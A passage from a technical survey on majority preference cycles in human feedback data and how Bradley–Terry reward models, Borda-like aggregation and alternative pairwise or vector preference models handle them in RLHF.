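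The votes usually quoted for May's whole group form a majority cycle: 39 to 23 for x over y, 57 to 5 for y over z, and 33 to 29 for z over x. If these counts are right, differences of taste between consistent students can't explain the result, because the three winning totals add up to 129 and 62 people with consistent rankings could produce at most 124.

The group cycle disappears if we exclude the 17 students who chose in a cycle. Among the other 45, y beats x by 23 to 22, y beats z by 40 to 5, and x beats z by 29 to 16. Reversing the one-vote result between x and y would not restore the cycle, because z loses to both. May's experiment is therefore weak support for the claim that researchers usually attach to it. The group cycle came from individual cycles, which May designed the options to produce.

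### If people ranked responses at random

Social choice theorists have calculated how often people with consistent preferences would form a majority cycle under various assumptions. The simplest assumption is that each person is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of three responses, independently of everyone else. Three people can then hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. They form a cycle only if one ranks the responses ABC, another BCA and the third CAB, or if they hold the three reversed rankings (CBA, ACB and BAC). Three people can divide each set of rankings among themselves in 6 ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, form a cycle.

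The probability rises to 8.7% for 101 people and levels off at about 8.8% for very large groups. That is well below the rate for coin flips, because someone with a consistent ranking who votes for one step of a cycle is less likely to vote for the other two. In a large group, the margins on the three pairs behave like normally distributed variables with a correlation of −1/3, and the chance that all three have the same sign is

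1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

These cycles would be extremely weak. If 10,000 people ranked the responses at random, the winner of a typical pair would get about 50.4% of the votes, which a developer would reasonably treat as a tie.

Another assumption is that every possible mix of the six rankings is equally likely. In one mix, 40% of people might hold one ranking and 3% another, so majorities can be large. Under this assumption, cycles occur 1 time in 16, or 6.25%, which agrees with the simulation by Liu and colleagues described earlier.

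Majority cycles can be more common than random rankings would produce. For example, three equal factions with the headache labellers' rankings always form a cycle. Random rankings are still often treated as close to a worst case, because any shared view of which response is better makes cycles less likely.

### More responses and small panels

More responses create more chances for a cycle. In simulations of 25 people with random rankings, 8% of runs with three responses had no response that beat all the others. This rose to 24% with five responses and 48% with ten.

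Liu and colleagues prove a general result about random rankings. With m ≥ 3 labellers and n ≥ 3 responses,

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on m or n. As the number of responses grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain.

To see why, suppose there are three labellers and the responses are divided into separate groups of three. If the rankings are random, each group independently has a 1-in-18 chance of containing a cycle. With 99 responses there are 33 groups, and the chance that at least one contains a cycle is 1 − (17/18)^33, or about 85%. With 300 responses it is 99.7%. The true chances are higher, since this calculation ignores cycles that include responses from more than one group.

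But the share of triples that form a cycle stays at 5.6% for three labellers, however many responses there are. Having no cycles at all is a demanding standard when there are many responses, because 100 responses form 161,700 triples and a single cycle among them is enough to fail it.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to rankings that aren't equally likely, using what they call the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight λ. A labeller draws her favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then draws each next choice from the remaining responses in the same way. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, the same formula holds, but the constants depend on those two numbers and on the number of labellers.

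This looks like a much stronger result, because some responses can now be better than others. But consider what the model implies about two responses, A and B. Draws of other responses don't affect which of the two comes first. When one of them is finally drawn, the chance that it is A is

P(A ≻ B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

If we set r(A) = ln λ_A and r(B) = ln λ_B, this is σ(r(A) − r(B)), the Bradley–Terry formula. So in the population the theorem describes, a Bradley–Terry reward function fits every preference probability exactly. The majorities are transitive if the weights differ, and if the weights are equal, every pair is tied, so no majority cycle can form.

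The cycles come entirely from sampling a small panel from this population. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, as in the first Bradley–Terry example, a panel of three labellers forms a cycle about 1.1% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than one time in a million. In the theorem, the number of labellers is fixed and the number of responses grows. If we instead fix a set of responses with different weights and add labellers, the probability of a cycle approaches zero.

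The same applies to their result about Condorcet winners. With three labellers, the chance that some response beats every other falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even when the weights differ. Yet in the population, the response with the largest weight beats all the others.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the theorems on cycles that, with high probability, reward models can't accurately capture human preferences. This is true of the majority votes of a small fixed panel when there are many responses, but not of the population in their model, so a developer who wants to serve that population should treat the panel's cycles as sampling error. Real populations may contain factions that the Luce model leaves out, and it would take data to find out whether these produce cycles that don't disappear with more labellers.

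### Elections and surveys

Elections have the best data on large groups, because many voters rank the same candidates. Cycles among them are rare.

| Data | Number of voters | How often a cycle occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 883 sets of three candidates from 84 Electoral Reform Society elections | 350 to 1,957 | 0.7% |
| Sets of three candidates rated in the American National Election Studies, 1970 to 2004 | 759 to 2,521 | 0.4% |
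| Nonpolitical polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service | At least 10 | 17% |
| The same service, larger polls only | At least 100 | 2.1% |
| The same service, largest polls only | At least 300 | 1.2% |

A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States from 2004 to 2022 contains one cycle, in a 2021 race for Minneapolis City Council, and the margins were narrow. Another cycle, in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, included a majority of 11,370 to 11,322.

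A summary of 37 studies gives a higher figure, with cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4%. But researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a cycle, so this is probably an overestimate. The summary also includes small bodies such as parliaments.

Makhijani and Ugander counted cyclic triples in seven elections with 10 to 16 candidates each. Of the 1,757 possible triples, 29 (1.7%) were cyclic, and 18 of those came from one election. They also used Jester, a collection of people's ratings of jokes, which is closer to the problem of judging text. Among 100 jokes, only 90 of the 161,700 triples were cyclic, or about 1 in 1,800, even though a sense of humour is very personal. Cycles were more common among characters in the video game *Street Fighter*, where one character's strengths can help it beat a particular opponent. There, 476 of 6,545 triples (7.3%) were cyclic,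 about 130 times the rate for jokes.

One reason for the low rates in elections is that political opinions are highly structured. If voters and candidates fell along a single left–right line, with single-peaked preferences, there would be no cycles. Real opinions are messier, but cycles are still rare in a model that places voters and candidates in a space and has each voter prefer the nearest candidate. In a comparison of 12 voting models, this one came closest to real ranked ballots. It gave a cycle 5% of the time with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000. Most of its cycles, like those in the Luce model, therefore come from having too few voters.

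Election results don't carry over directly to RLHF. Candidates usually differ in ways that voters recognise, and some are much more popular than others. A language model's responses to one prompt may be of similar quality but differ in length, tone and detail, and labellers' opinions about these qualities may not line up as neatly as their political views. The joke ratings are somewhat reassuring, but jokes vary a lot in how funny people find them, and each person's ratings could not form a cycle because they were numbers.

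### People judging AI outputs

No published study seems to have counted majority cycles among people judging text responses to the same prompts. The closest evidence concerns images. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers judge posters, logos and other designs from four image models. They split ten designers into two panels of five. Each designer compared all six pairs of images for a prompt, and the researchers converted each designer's answers into a ranking before counting majorities. This removes any individual cycles, so the majority cycles can only come from disagreement between designers.

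One panel judged five qualities and the other judged four, with 80 different prompts for each quality.

| What the designers judged | Prompts with a majority cycle |
| --- | --- |
| Overall preference, first panel | 15.0% |
| Mood and tone | 12.5% |
| Visual hierarchy | 8.7% |
| Colour harmony | 13.8% |
| Typographic craft | 7.5% |
| Overall preference, second panel | 15.0% |
| Colour accuracy | 11.3% |
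| Spatial accuracy | 15.0% |
| Whether the text matched the prompt | 6.2% |

If five people ranked four images at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle on 21% of prompts. Four of the nine rates are significantly below that. Both rates for overall preference, the judgement most like the one that RLHF labellers make, are also below 21%, but with only 80 prompts the difference could be due to chance. The rates in the table correspond to roughly 2% to 8% of triples, using the same conversion as for the AI judge's rate per prompt.

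Zhu and colleagues ran the same count on other datasets, reducing each to groups of five people and four items. They found cycles in 10.7% of groups for sushi and 14.6% for films, about the same rate as for graphic design. The rate was lower, at 6.0%, for AI images from the HPSv2 dataset.

Five people are too few to tell us what a population prefers. The designers split three to two on 47% of the pairs, so the majority on any of those pairs would have reversed if one designer on the winning side had changed their mind. Some of the cycles would probably disappear with a larger panel, as they do in polls and elections.

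The low rates suggest that the designers didn't often split into three groups like the headache labellers, but they don't rule out factions altogether. If three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and two rank them D, C, B, A, the two factions are completely opposed, yet the majorities follow the larger one and form no cycle. Zhu and colleagues argue that the results do rule factions out, because factions with incompatible tastes would push cycles above the random rate. This example shows that such factions don't always produce cycles.

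### Why existing preference data can't answer the question

Most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, which isn't enough to establish a majority. If people are evenly split on all three pairs and a developer collects one label for each, the labels will form a cycle a quarter of the time, even though there is no majority preference on any pair. Rankings from several people are more useful, but only if the dataset records who gave which ranking. Zhu and colleagues note that HPSv2's training set has one person's judgement for each pair, and that the public version of ImageReward, another collection of judgements on AI images, doesn't identify who gave each ranking.

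Labellers also contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study of how people want a language model to use what it remembers about them. Ten participants judged some pairs of responses again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had originally called a response only slightly better, and the researchers left those comparisons out of later tests.

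If slips explain all the disagreement, as in Birnbaum's model, labellers choose against their own preference about 20% of the time. Some participants may have changed their minds, and ten people are a small sample, but we can use 20% to see how much the number of labels matters. Suppose everyone agrees on one ranking of three responses and each label is wrong 20% of the time.

| Labels per pair | How often the majority is wrong on a pair | How often the three majorities form a cycle |
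| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

With one label per pair, a dataset could contain cycles in 16% of its triples even if no labellers disagree. With five labels per pair, the rate is still in the same range as the designers' 2% to 8%, although the two aren't strictly comparable because each designer's answers were made consistent first. Counting cycles therefore requires either many labels per pair or a careful estimate of how many cycles chance would produce.

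### Cycles that researchers build from several criteria

Some papers report many cycles because the researchers constructed them. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn cyclic preferences. They built their test sets from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI judge rated responses on separate criteria. Each step of a cycle uses a different criterion. In one set, the first response beats the second on honesty, the second beats the third on truthfulness, and the third beats the first on helpfulness. The other three sets use different combinations that include instruction following.

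A cycle like this can exist even when there is an obvious overall ranking. Suppose three responses have these ratings:

| Response | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness, but A has the highest total score and C the lowest. If each criterion counted as one labeller's vote, A would beat both B and C, and B would beat C, each by 2 to 1. Only someone who judged each pair on the criterion listed above would have the cyclic preference. Zhang and colleagues' test sets are a reasonable way to check what a model can represent, but they provide no evidence about how often people's preferences form a cycle.

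*Beyond Arrow* treats criteria as voters. It uses language models' results on 57 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and compares the models on six measures, including accuracy, running time and length of output. For each subject, it searches every set of three measures for three models that form a majority cycle. It finds at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The 89% figure is how often a large search finds at least one cycle. There are 20 ways to choose three measures out of six, and each gives another set of majorities for every three models. As with a large number of responses, the chance of at least one cycle can be close to 100% even when only a small share of triples are cyclic. Speed and accuracy also often conflict, so these measures are more likely to disagree than labellers who all want a good answer.

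May's students fall between these cases and ordinary labelling, because May chose the conflicting qualities but the students decided how to weigh them. A majority cycle would count as natural only if it appeared when people judged ordinary responses by their usual standards.

### A study that could settle it

Evidence from elections and jokes suggests that strong cycles are uncommon in large groups, perhaps around 1% of triples or less. Evidence from small panels suggests rates of several percent, though much of that could be chance. None of this evidence comes from people comparing a chatbot's answers, so it is only a rough guide to how often cycles would occur there.

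A direct test would need a random sample of ordinary prompts, with three responses to each from the same current model. Choosing prompts because people disagree about them would inflate the rate of cycles, although researchers could study those prompts separately. For each prompt, about 100 people should judge all three pairs, with the order of the pairs and the position of the responses randomized.

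With 200 prompts, this would take 60,000 judgements. A hundred labels per pair give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on each share, enough to confirm a majority of 60% but not one of 55%. Researchers could then collect 400 new labels from different people for each pair in every triple that formed a cycle, which would halve the margin of error. A cycle that came from chance would usually disappear in the new sample.

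The study should also repeat some comparisons to estimate how often people make mistakes. It should report whether each majority cycle remains when people whose own choices formed a cycle are excluded, since May's apparently didn't. Two hundred prompts would be enough to distinguish a cycle rate of 5% (about ten cycles) from a rate of 1% (about two).

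## What does a reward model learn from cyclic preferences?

No set of rewards can match every majority in a preference cycle, so what a reward model learns from the cycle depends on factors such as how often each pair appears in the data and how large each majority is.

### Fitting Bradley–Terry to a cycle

The even cycle in the headache example has two-thirds majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair.

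The best fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If A wins more often in the data than the model predicts, raising A's reward lowers the loss, and if A wins less often, lowering its reward does. In the even cycle, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. That averages 50%, the win rate the model predicts when rewards are equal, so the best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

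The average loss is then ln 2, or 0.693 per comparison. A model that could predict two thirds for each step of the cycle would reach 0.637. The loss is also 0.693 when labellers are evenly split on all three pairs, so a developer who looked only at the loss couldn't tell a cycle from a lack of preference.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting Bradley–Terry minimises an average mismatch between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights affect the result only when Bradley–Terry can't match every probability, in which case they determine which errors it makes.

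Suppose the developer compares A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs. The labellers' preferences haven't changed, but the best-fitting rewards are now about +0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. The sampling scheme has created the ranking A, C, B, which matches only the majority preference for A over B, while A, B, C would match two of the three majority preferences. C ends up in the middle because it still wins half of its comparisons.

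Sampling can change a ranking even when the preferences contain no cycle. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that favours responses according to how often they beat a sample of other responses. They prove that for some transitive preferences, the choice of sample can put the best response in any position except last. This can't happen if the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

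The way developers build a dataset can also hide a cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if developers independently draw every winner from one model and every loser from another, Bradley–Terry can fit the data exactly. This would be true even if people's judgements of the same responses formed a cycle.

### A small change in the population

Munos and colleagues describe three types of people who judge responses y₁, y₂ and y₃. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. On the other pairs, each type is equally likely to pick either response. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two each make up 1/3 + ε/2.

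If ε = 0.04, about 29% of people are type 1 and 35% belong to each of the other two types. With all pairs sampled equally, the fitted rewards are about 0.04 for y₁, 0 for y₃ and −0.04 for y₂.

| Pair | Share in the data | Bradley–Terry prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ over y₂ | 35% | 52% |
| y₁ over y₃ | 68% | 51% |
| y₃ over y₂ | 68% | 51% |

The reward model ranks y₁ first, although 65% of people prefer y₂ to it. If ε is −0.04 instead, their rewards swap and y₂ ranks first, even though each majority still prefers the same response and none has changed by more than 4 percentage points. Munos and colleagues use the example to argue for a maximal lottery, a mix of responses whose proportions would change only slightly under the same change in ε.

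In practice, chance could easily decide which response ranks first. With 100 labels per pair, the standard error of the gap between the rewards of y₁ and y₂ is about 0.16, twice the gap itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues similarly argue that, in an even cycle, randomness in training would probably leave one response with a slightly higher reward than the others.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda score

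A response's Borda score is the probability that it is preferred to another response, averaged over all the other responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda score if the data are unlimited, all pairs are equally likely to appear, and the model can give each response any reward.

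The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each response's expected win rate equals its actual win rate. The model predicts that a response with a higher reward will do better against every rival, so that response has a higher expected win rate. Its actual win rate, which is its Borda score, must therefore also be higher. In the example with ε = 0.04, the Borda scores are 51.5% for y₁, 50% for y₃ and 48.5% for y₂.

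Borda scores can rank another option above a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2 and is most people's favourite. But if each person gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second, which is equivalent to the Borda score, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A Bradley–Terry fit predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

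Including green changes which colour gets the highest reward, even though green is nobody's first choice. If the only colours were red and blue, blue would get the higher reward. With green included, red wins because everyone prefers it to green, while only 3 of 5 prefer blue to green. This doesn't settle whether Borda is a defensible way to combine preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue best falsely claimed to prefer green to red, blue would win, because it would still have 6 points while green would have 5 and red only 4.

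They are more broadly concerned with information that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give information about it a low score. The model's input doesn't include which users need the grant or how much it matters to them.

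### When the reward model has limited features

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give any number to any response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that fitting one with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with many similar losses, can violate two conditions:

- Pareto optimality, which requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
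- Pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to follow the majorities on every pair whenever some linear reward could do so.

These failures can occur even if every pair appears equally often.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the first failure with a simplified account of Ge and colleagues' example. It has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Response A has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, B has 1 of each, and C has neither. Suppose two thirds of labellers value detail and warmth equally, so they rank A, B, C. The rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank C, B, A.

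Every step of the first ranking has the same two-thirds majority, so the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. A has one more unit of detail than B and the same warmth, while B has one more unit of both detail and warmth than C. The two reward gaps can therefore be equal only if warmth has no weight.

If we add a copy of C with 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth, everyone prefers the copy to C. The first group gains more from the warmth than it loses from the missing detail, and the second group prefers less detail. But the reward model counts only detail, so it gives the copy a lower reward than C. Giving warmth some weight would correct the order of this nearly identical pair but worsen the fit on pairs with large differences. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each response, and these additions barely change the weights.

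Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward functions can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. In an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality but can disagree with consistent majorities. These theorems show that failures are possible but don't establish how common they are. A full-sized reward model learns its own features and should be able to fit a handful of responses to one prompt without this problem.

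### When each pair has one label

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice despite violating such basic conditions. They answer that developers usually collect only one label per pair of responses, because labels are expensive. They prove that if every pair has exactly one label and the reward model can assign any reward to each response, Bradley–Terry gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It also recovers the full majority ranking if the labels contain no cycle.

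With one label per pair, each preference probability is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many other responses it beat. A response that beat all the others must rank first. If three labels form a cycle, each response has one win, so all three get equal rewards.

However, the "majority" in this theorem is a single person's opinion, so the winner in the data may not be the winner among all labellers. In the colour example, suppose a randomly chosen person judges each pair. Red always beats green, and blue has a 60% chance of beating each of the others. Blue therefore wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. The theorem holds in every case, but the reward model is more likely to rank red first than to rank blue first, even though blue is the true Condorcet winner.

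A real reward model also learns from other prompts, where different people may have judged similar pairs. The more it averages over their labels, the more its rewards should move back towards the population's Borda scores.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", because it depends on developers not paying for more labels. When a pair has several labels, they suggest training on the majority vote as a single label. The rewards then rank responses by how many majorities they win, which is the Copeland rule. Blue would win two, red one and green none. This rule ranks a Condorcet winner first, but it ignores the size of each majority and still produces a tie in a cycle of three.

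### Separating scores from cycles

A set of preferences can be partly cyclic. *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) shows that the majority margins among three options can always be split in exactly one way into a part given by differences between the options' scores and a purely cyclic part.

In Condorcet's cycle with 60 voters, the margins are 6, 24 and 10 votes, which add up to 40. The cyclic part of each margin is a third of that total, or about 13.3 votes. Subtracting it from each margin leaves three numbers that add up to zero, so they can be differences between scores.

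| Pair | Votes | Margin | Part explained by scores | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 33 to 27 | 6 | −7.3 | 13.3 |
| B over C | 42 to 18 | 24 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| C over A | 35 to 25 | 10 | −3.3 | 13.3 |

The scores are 6 for B, −1.3 for A and −4.7 for C, which gives the same order as the Borda ranking. If all pairs appear equally often, a Bradley–Terry model learns rewards of about 0.20 for B, −0.04 for A and −0.16 for C. It predicts 44% for A over B, 59% for B over C and 47% for C over A, but the true shares are 55%, 70% and 58%. Each prediction is about 11 percentage points too low because the rewards leave out the cyclic part of the preferences.

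A majority cycle appears only if the cyclic part outweighs the scores on every pair where the two conflict. In Condorcet's other example, the cyclic part is 6 votes per pair and runs in the opposite direction, from A to C to B and back to A. But the scores put C ahead of A by 20, so C still beats A and there is no cycle.

One person's ranking also has a cyclic part. Someone who ranks A, B, C contributes one vote to A over B, one to B over C, and minus one to C over A. These votes sum to 1, so the cyclic part is a third of a vote per pair, which the scores don't show. When we combine the three headache labellers' votes, their scores cancel out and their cyclic parts add up to one vote per pair, which is the 2-to-1 margin at each step.

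In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) extend the split to any number of options, even when some pairs are missing. They suggest using the size of the cyclic part to judge how far to trust a ranking. The cycles may also be confined to options of similar quality. In their example, diners might have no consistent ranking of caviar, foie gras and truffles, or of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, but nearly all of them might prefer anything in the first group to anything in the second. A reward model could likewise separate good responses from bad ones reliably but rank the best few arbitrarily, and those are the responses reinforcement learning favours.

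Preferences can have a larger cyclic part when there are more responses to compare. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 preference probabilities but only n − 1 score differences to describe them. This leaves one number unexplained for three responses, while for nine responses, 8 score differences have to describe 36 probabilities. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds a preference model with separate components for the transitive and cyclic parts, so that the model can learn what the scores miss.

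The Bradley–Terry model uses log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), rather than vote margins. It can fit the preferences exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states. In the even cycle they add up to 3 ln 2 (about 2.08). A total of zero doesn't guarantee that the rewards are right. If hurried labellers consistently favour concise answers or familiar formats, Bradley–Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly, even if the labellers would have chosen differently after careful thought.

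### Does a more detailed reward model help?

A reward model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its features, and computes the reward from that list. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. Embedding loss comes from failing to distinguish responses that people treat differently. Agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding preserves but no set of rewards can match.

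In the even cycle, an embedding that can't distinguish two of the three responses hides the cycle, because the preferences for and against them cancel out. All of the avoidable loss, about 0.06 per comparison, is then embedding loss. If the embedding distinguishes all three, the cycle becomes visible and the same 0.06 becomes agreement cost, but the rewards are no better.

Dong and colleagues measured embedding loss and agreement cost on simulated preferences and on real data about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As they made the embeddings more detailed, the loss fell and the cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they present as a tradeoff.

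But extra detail can't raise the lowest loss a reward model could reach on the same data, since the model could ignore the detail. Where the total went up, the cause must be how they fitted the rewards or estimated the loss. Agreement cost doesn't measure majority cycles either, because transitive preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry curve also produce it. That probably explains most of the agreement cost for the jokes, where Makhijani and Ugander found very few cycles.

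### What happens when a language model trains on the rewards

In classic RLHF without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a fully optimised language model always gives the response with the highest reward, however small the margin. In the example, it would always answer y₁ if ε = 0.04 and y₂ if ε = −0.04.

The penalty weakens this effect. At the optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/τ), where r is its reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the three responses start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, the model gives y₁ 47% of the time, y₃ 32% and y₂ 21%. If τ is 0.01, it gives y₁ 98% of the time, even though the reward gap responsible could easily be due to chance.

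Cycles cause a different problem if developers keep collecting comparisons of the model's latest responses. Suppose the model in the even cycle currently gives A half of the time, and B and C a quarter each. Pairs sampled from its responses will then compare A with each rival twice as often as they compare B with C. C usually beats A and B usually loses to A, so the new rewards are about 0.17 for C, 0 for A and −0.17 for B.

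Training on these rewards shifts the model towards C. Once C is common, B gets the highest reward because it beats C, and once B is common, A does. Training can keep shifting the model towards whichever response beats its most common one.

Chen and colleagues analyse this process for IPO. In their setup, three settings control each round of training:

- β is the size of the update.
- λ is the share of comparison responses that come from the current model instead of a fixed source.
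- α is how far the reference model, which the penalty keeps the new model close to, follows the current model instead of staying fixed.

For an even cycle in which each step has a majority of 1/2 + a, an equal mix of the three responses is a resting point. But a model that starts near this mix will move away and keep oscillating if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

For two-thirds majorities, a is 1/6. If the reference model stays fixed (α = 0), oscillation requires βλ above about 10.4. At α = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 4.5. If the reference model always follows the current one (α = 1), any positive βλ causes oscillation. Chen and colleagues also prove that the process settles down for any preferences if α and βλ are small enough. Developers can therefore prevent oscillation by making smaller updates, keeping the reference model closer to a fixed one, or including more responses from other sources.

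They tested this with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses, they chose one quality at random and converted the difference in scores on that quality into a preference probability. This produced 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with strong stochastic transitivity. The number of cycles depends on this construction, so, as with Zhang and colleagues' test sets, it doesn't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic.

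In simulations of 3,000 rounds, raising α or βλ made the cyclic cases oscillate more on average, though the amount varied widely between cases. In the transitive cases, the same changes made the model collapse onto the top response. Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour for DPO. The simulations tracked only the probabilities of four responses and didn't train a language model, so they don't show how strongly a real one would oscillate. They suggest that getting the same answer from a model every time isn't evidence of a cycle, since repeated training can cause this with transitive preferences.

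## What can be used instead of a single ranking?

To replace a reward function, developers need both a model that can represent cyclic preferences and a rule for choosing a response when every response loses to some other one. They need the rule because even a model that perfectly predicts all three majorities in the headache example doesn't determine which answer a chatbot should give.

### Reading two responses together

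A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs P(A ≻ B). It doesn't score each response separately, so its predictions for different pairs don't constrain each other and can form any cycle. Munos and colleagues built one for summaries by telling a language model that it was an expert rater and asking it to output 1 or 2 to indicate the better summary.

A pairwise model is also less affected by how often each pair is sampled. In an even cycle, comparing A with B more often than the other pairs changes the rewards a Bradley–Terry model learns, whereas a pairwise model only gets a more precise estimate for that pair. Munos and colleagues add that developers could therefore keep one preference model through several rounds of training and update it with new comparisons, although it may still be unreliable on kinds of response that were rare in its training data.

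The main drawback of pairwise models is the extra computation. A reward model scores 64 responses in 64 passes, but a pairwise model has 2,016 pairs to compare. Pairwise models also have position bias, and Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training doesn't fully fix it. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the computation.

### A vector for each response

The General Preference Model from Zhang and colleagues reads each response once, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single number. A simple formula then compares any two vectors. In the smallest version, A has the vector (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and

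s(A ≻ B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, with P(A ≻ B) = σ(s(A ≻ B)).

The formula is skew-symmetric, which means swapping A and B changes only the sign of the result. P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) therefore add up to 1, and the order in which the responses are entered doesn't affect the predicted preference.

If every vector has length 1, we can draw them as arrows from the centre of a circle. The score s(A ≻ B) is then the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise. Suppose A points to 0°, B to 120° and C to 240°. The angles from A to B, from B to C and from C to A are all 120°. The sine of 120° is 0.866, and σ(0.866) is about 0.70, so the model predicts that about 70% of labellers prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A.

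No mix of consistent labellers could produce a cycle that strong, because the three shares add up to more than 2. But the model also learns a scaling factor for each prompt. A factor of 0.8 reduces the shares to two thirds, as in the headache example.

The same formula can represent a ranking. If all the arrows lie within half a circle, each one beats every arrow anticlockwise of it, so there is no cycle. If the arrows can have any length, Bradley–Terry is a special case, because the score becomes r(A) − r(B) when the first number in each vector is the response's reward r and the second is 1. For vectors with more than two numbers, the formula adds up the scores from several pairs of numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with enough numbers can reproduce any set of preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

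The General Preference Model and Bradley–Terry were tested on cyclic preferences constructed from UltraFeedback, using a small language model, Gemma 2B. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly on all four test sets. Bradley–Terry got 50.0% on one and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the others. A reward model can get at most two of every three comparisons right, or 67%.

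Both models were also tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses. With Gemma 2B, the General Preference Model scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9%. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Each prompt in this test has only one pair of responses, so there are no cycles to represent, and the improvement probably has another cause, such as the extra flexibility of a longer output vector. The General Preference Model's reported scores are also the best from four vector lengths.

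### Adding a cyclic part to a reward

Suppose three flawed responses form a cycle and a fourth, D, beats all of them. Vectors with two numbers, one vector per response, can't represent this. If each vector is drawn as an arrow, D beats only the arrows in the half-circle anticlockwise of it, and three arrows that form a cycle never fit into half a circle. Vectors with four numbers can represent some such cases. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that, however many numbers each vector has, there are some cycles for which no vector can represent a response that beats every member.

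The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model avoids the problem by adding an ordinary reward to the vector score:

s(A ≻ B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score.

The cyclic score has a maximum size, so a large enough r(D) puts D ahead of every response in the cycle. The model still processes each response only once.

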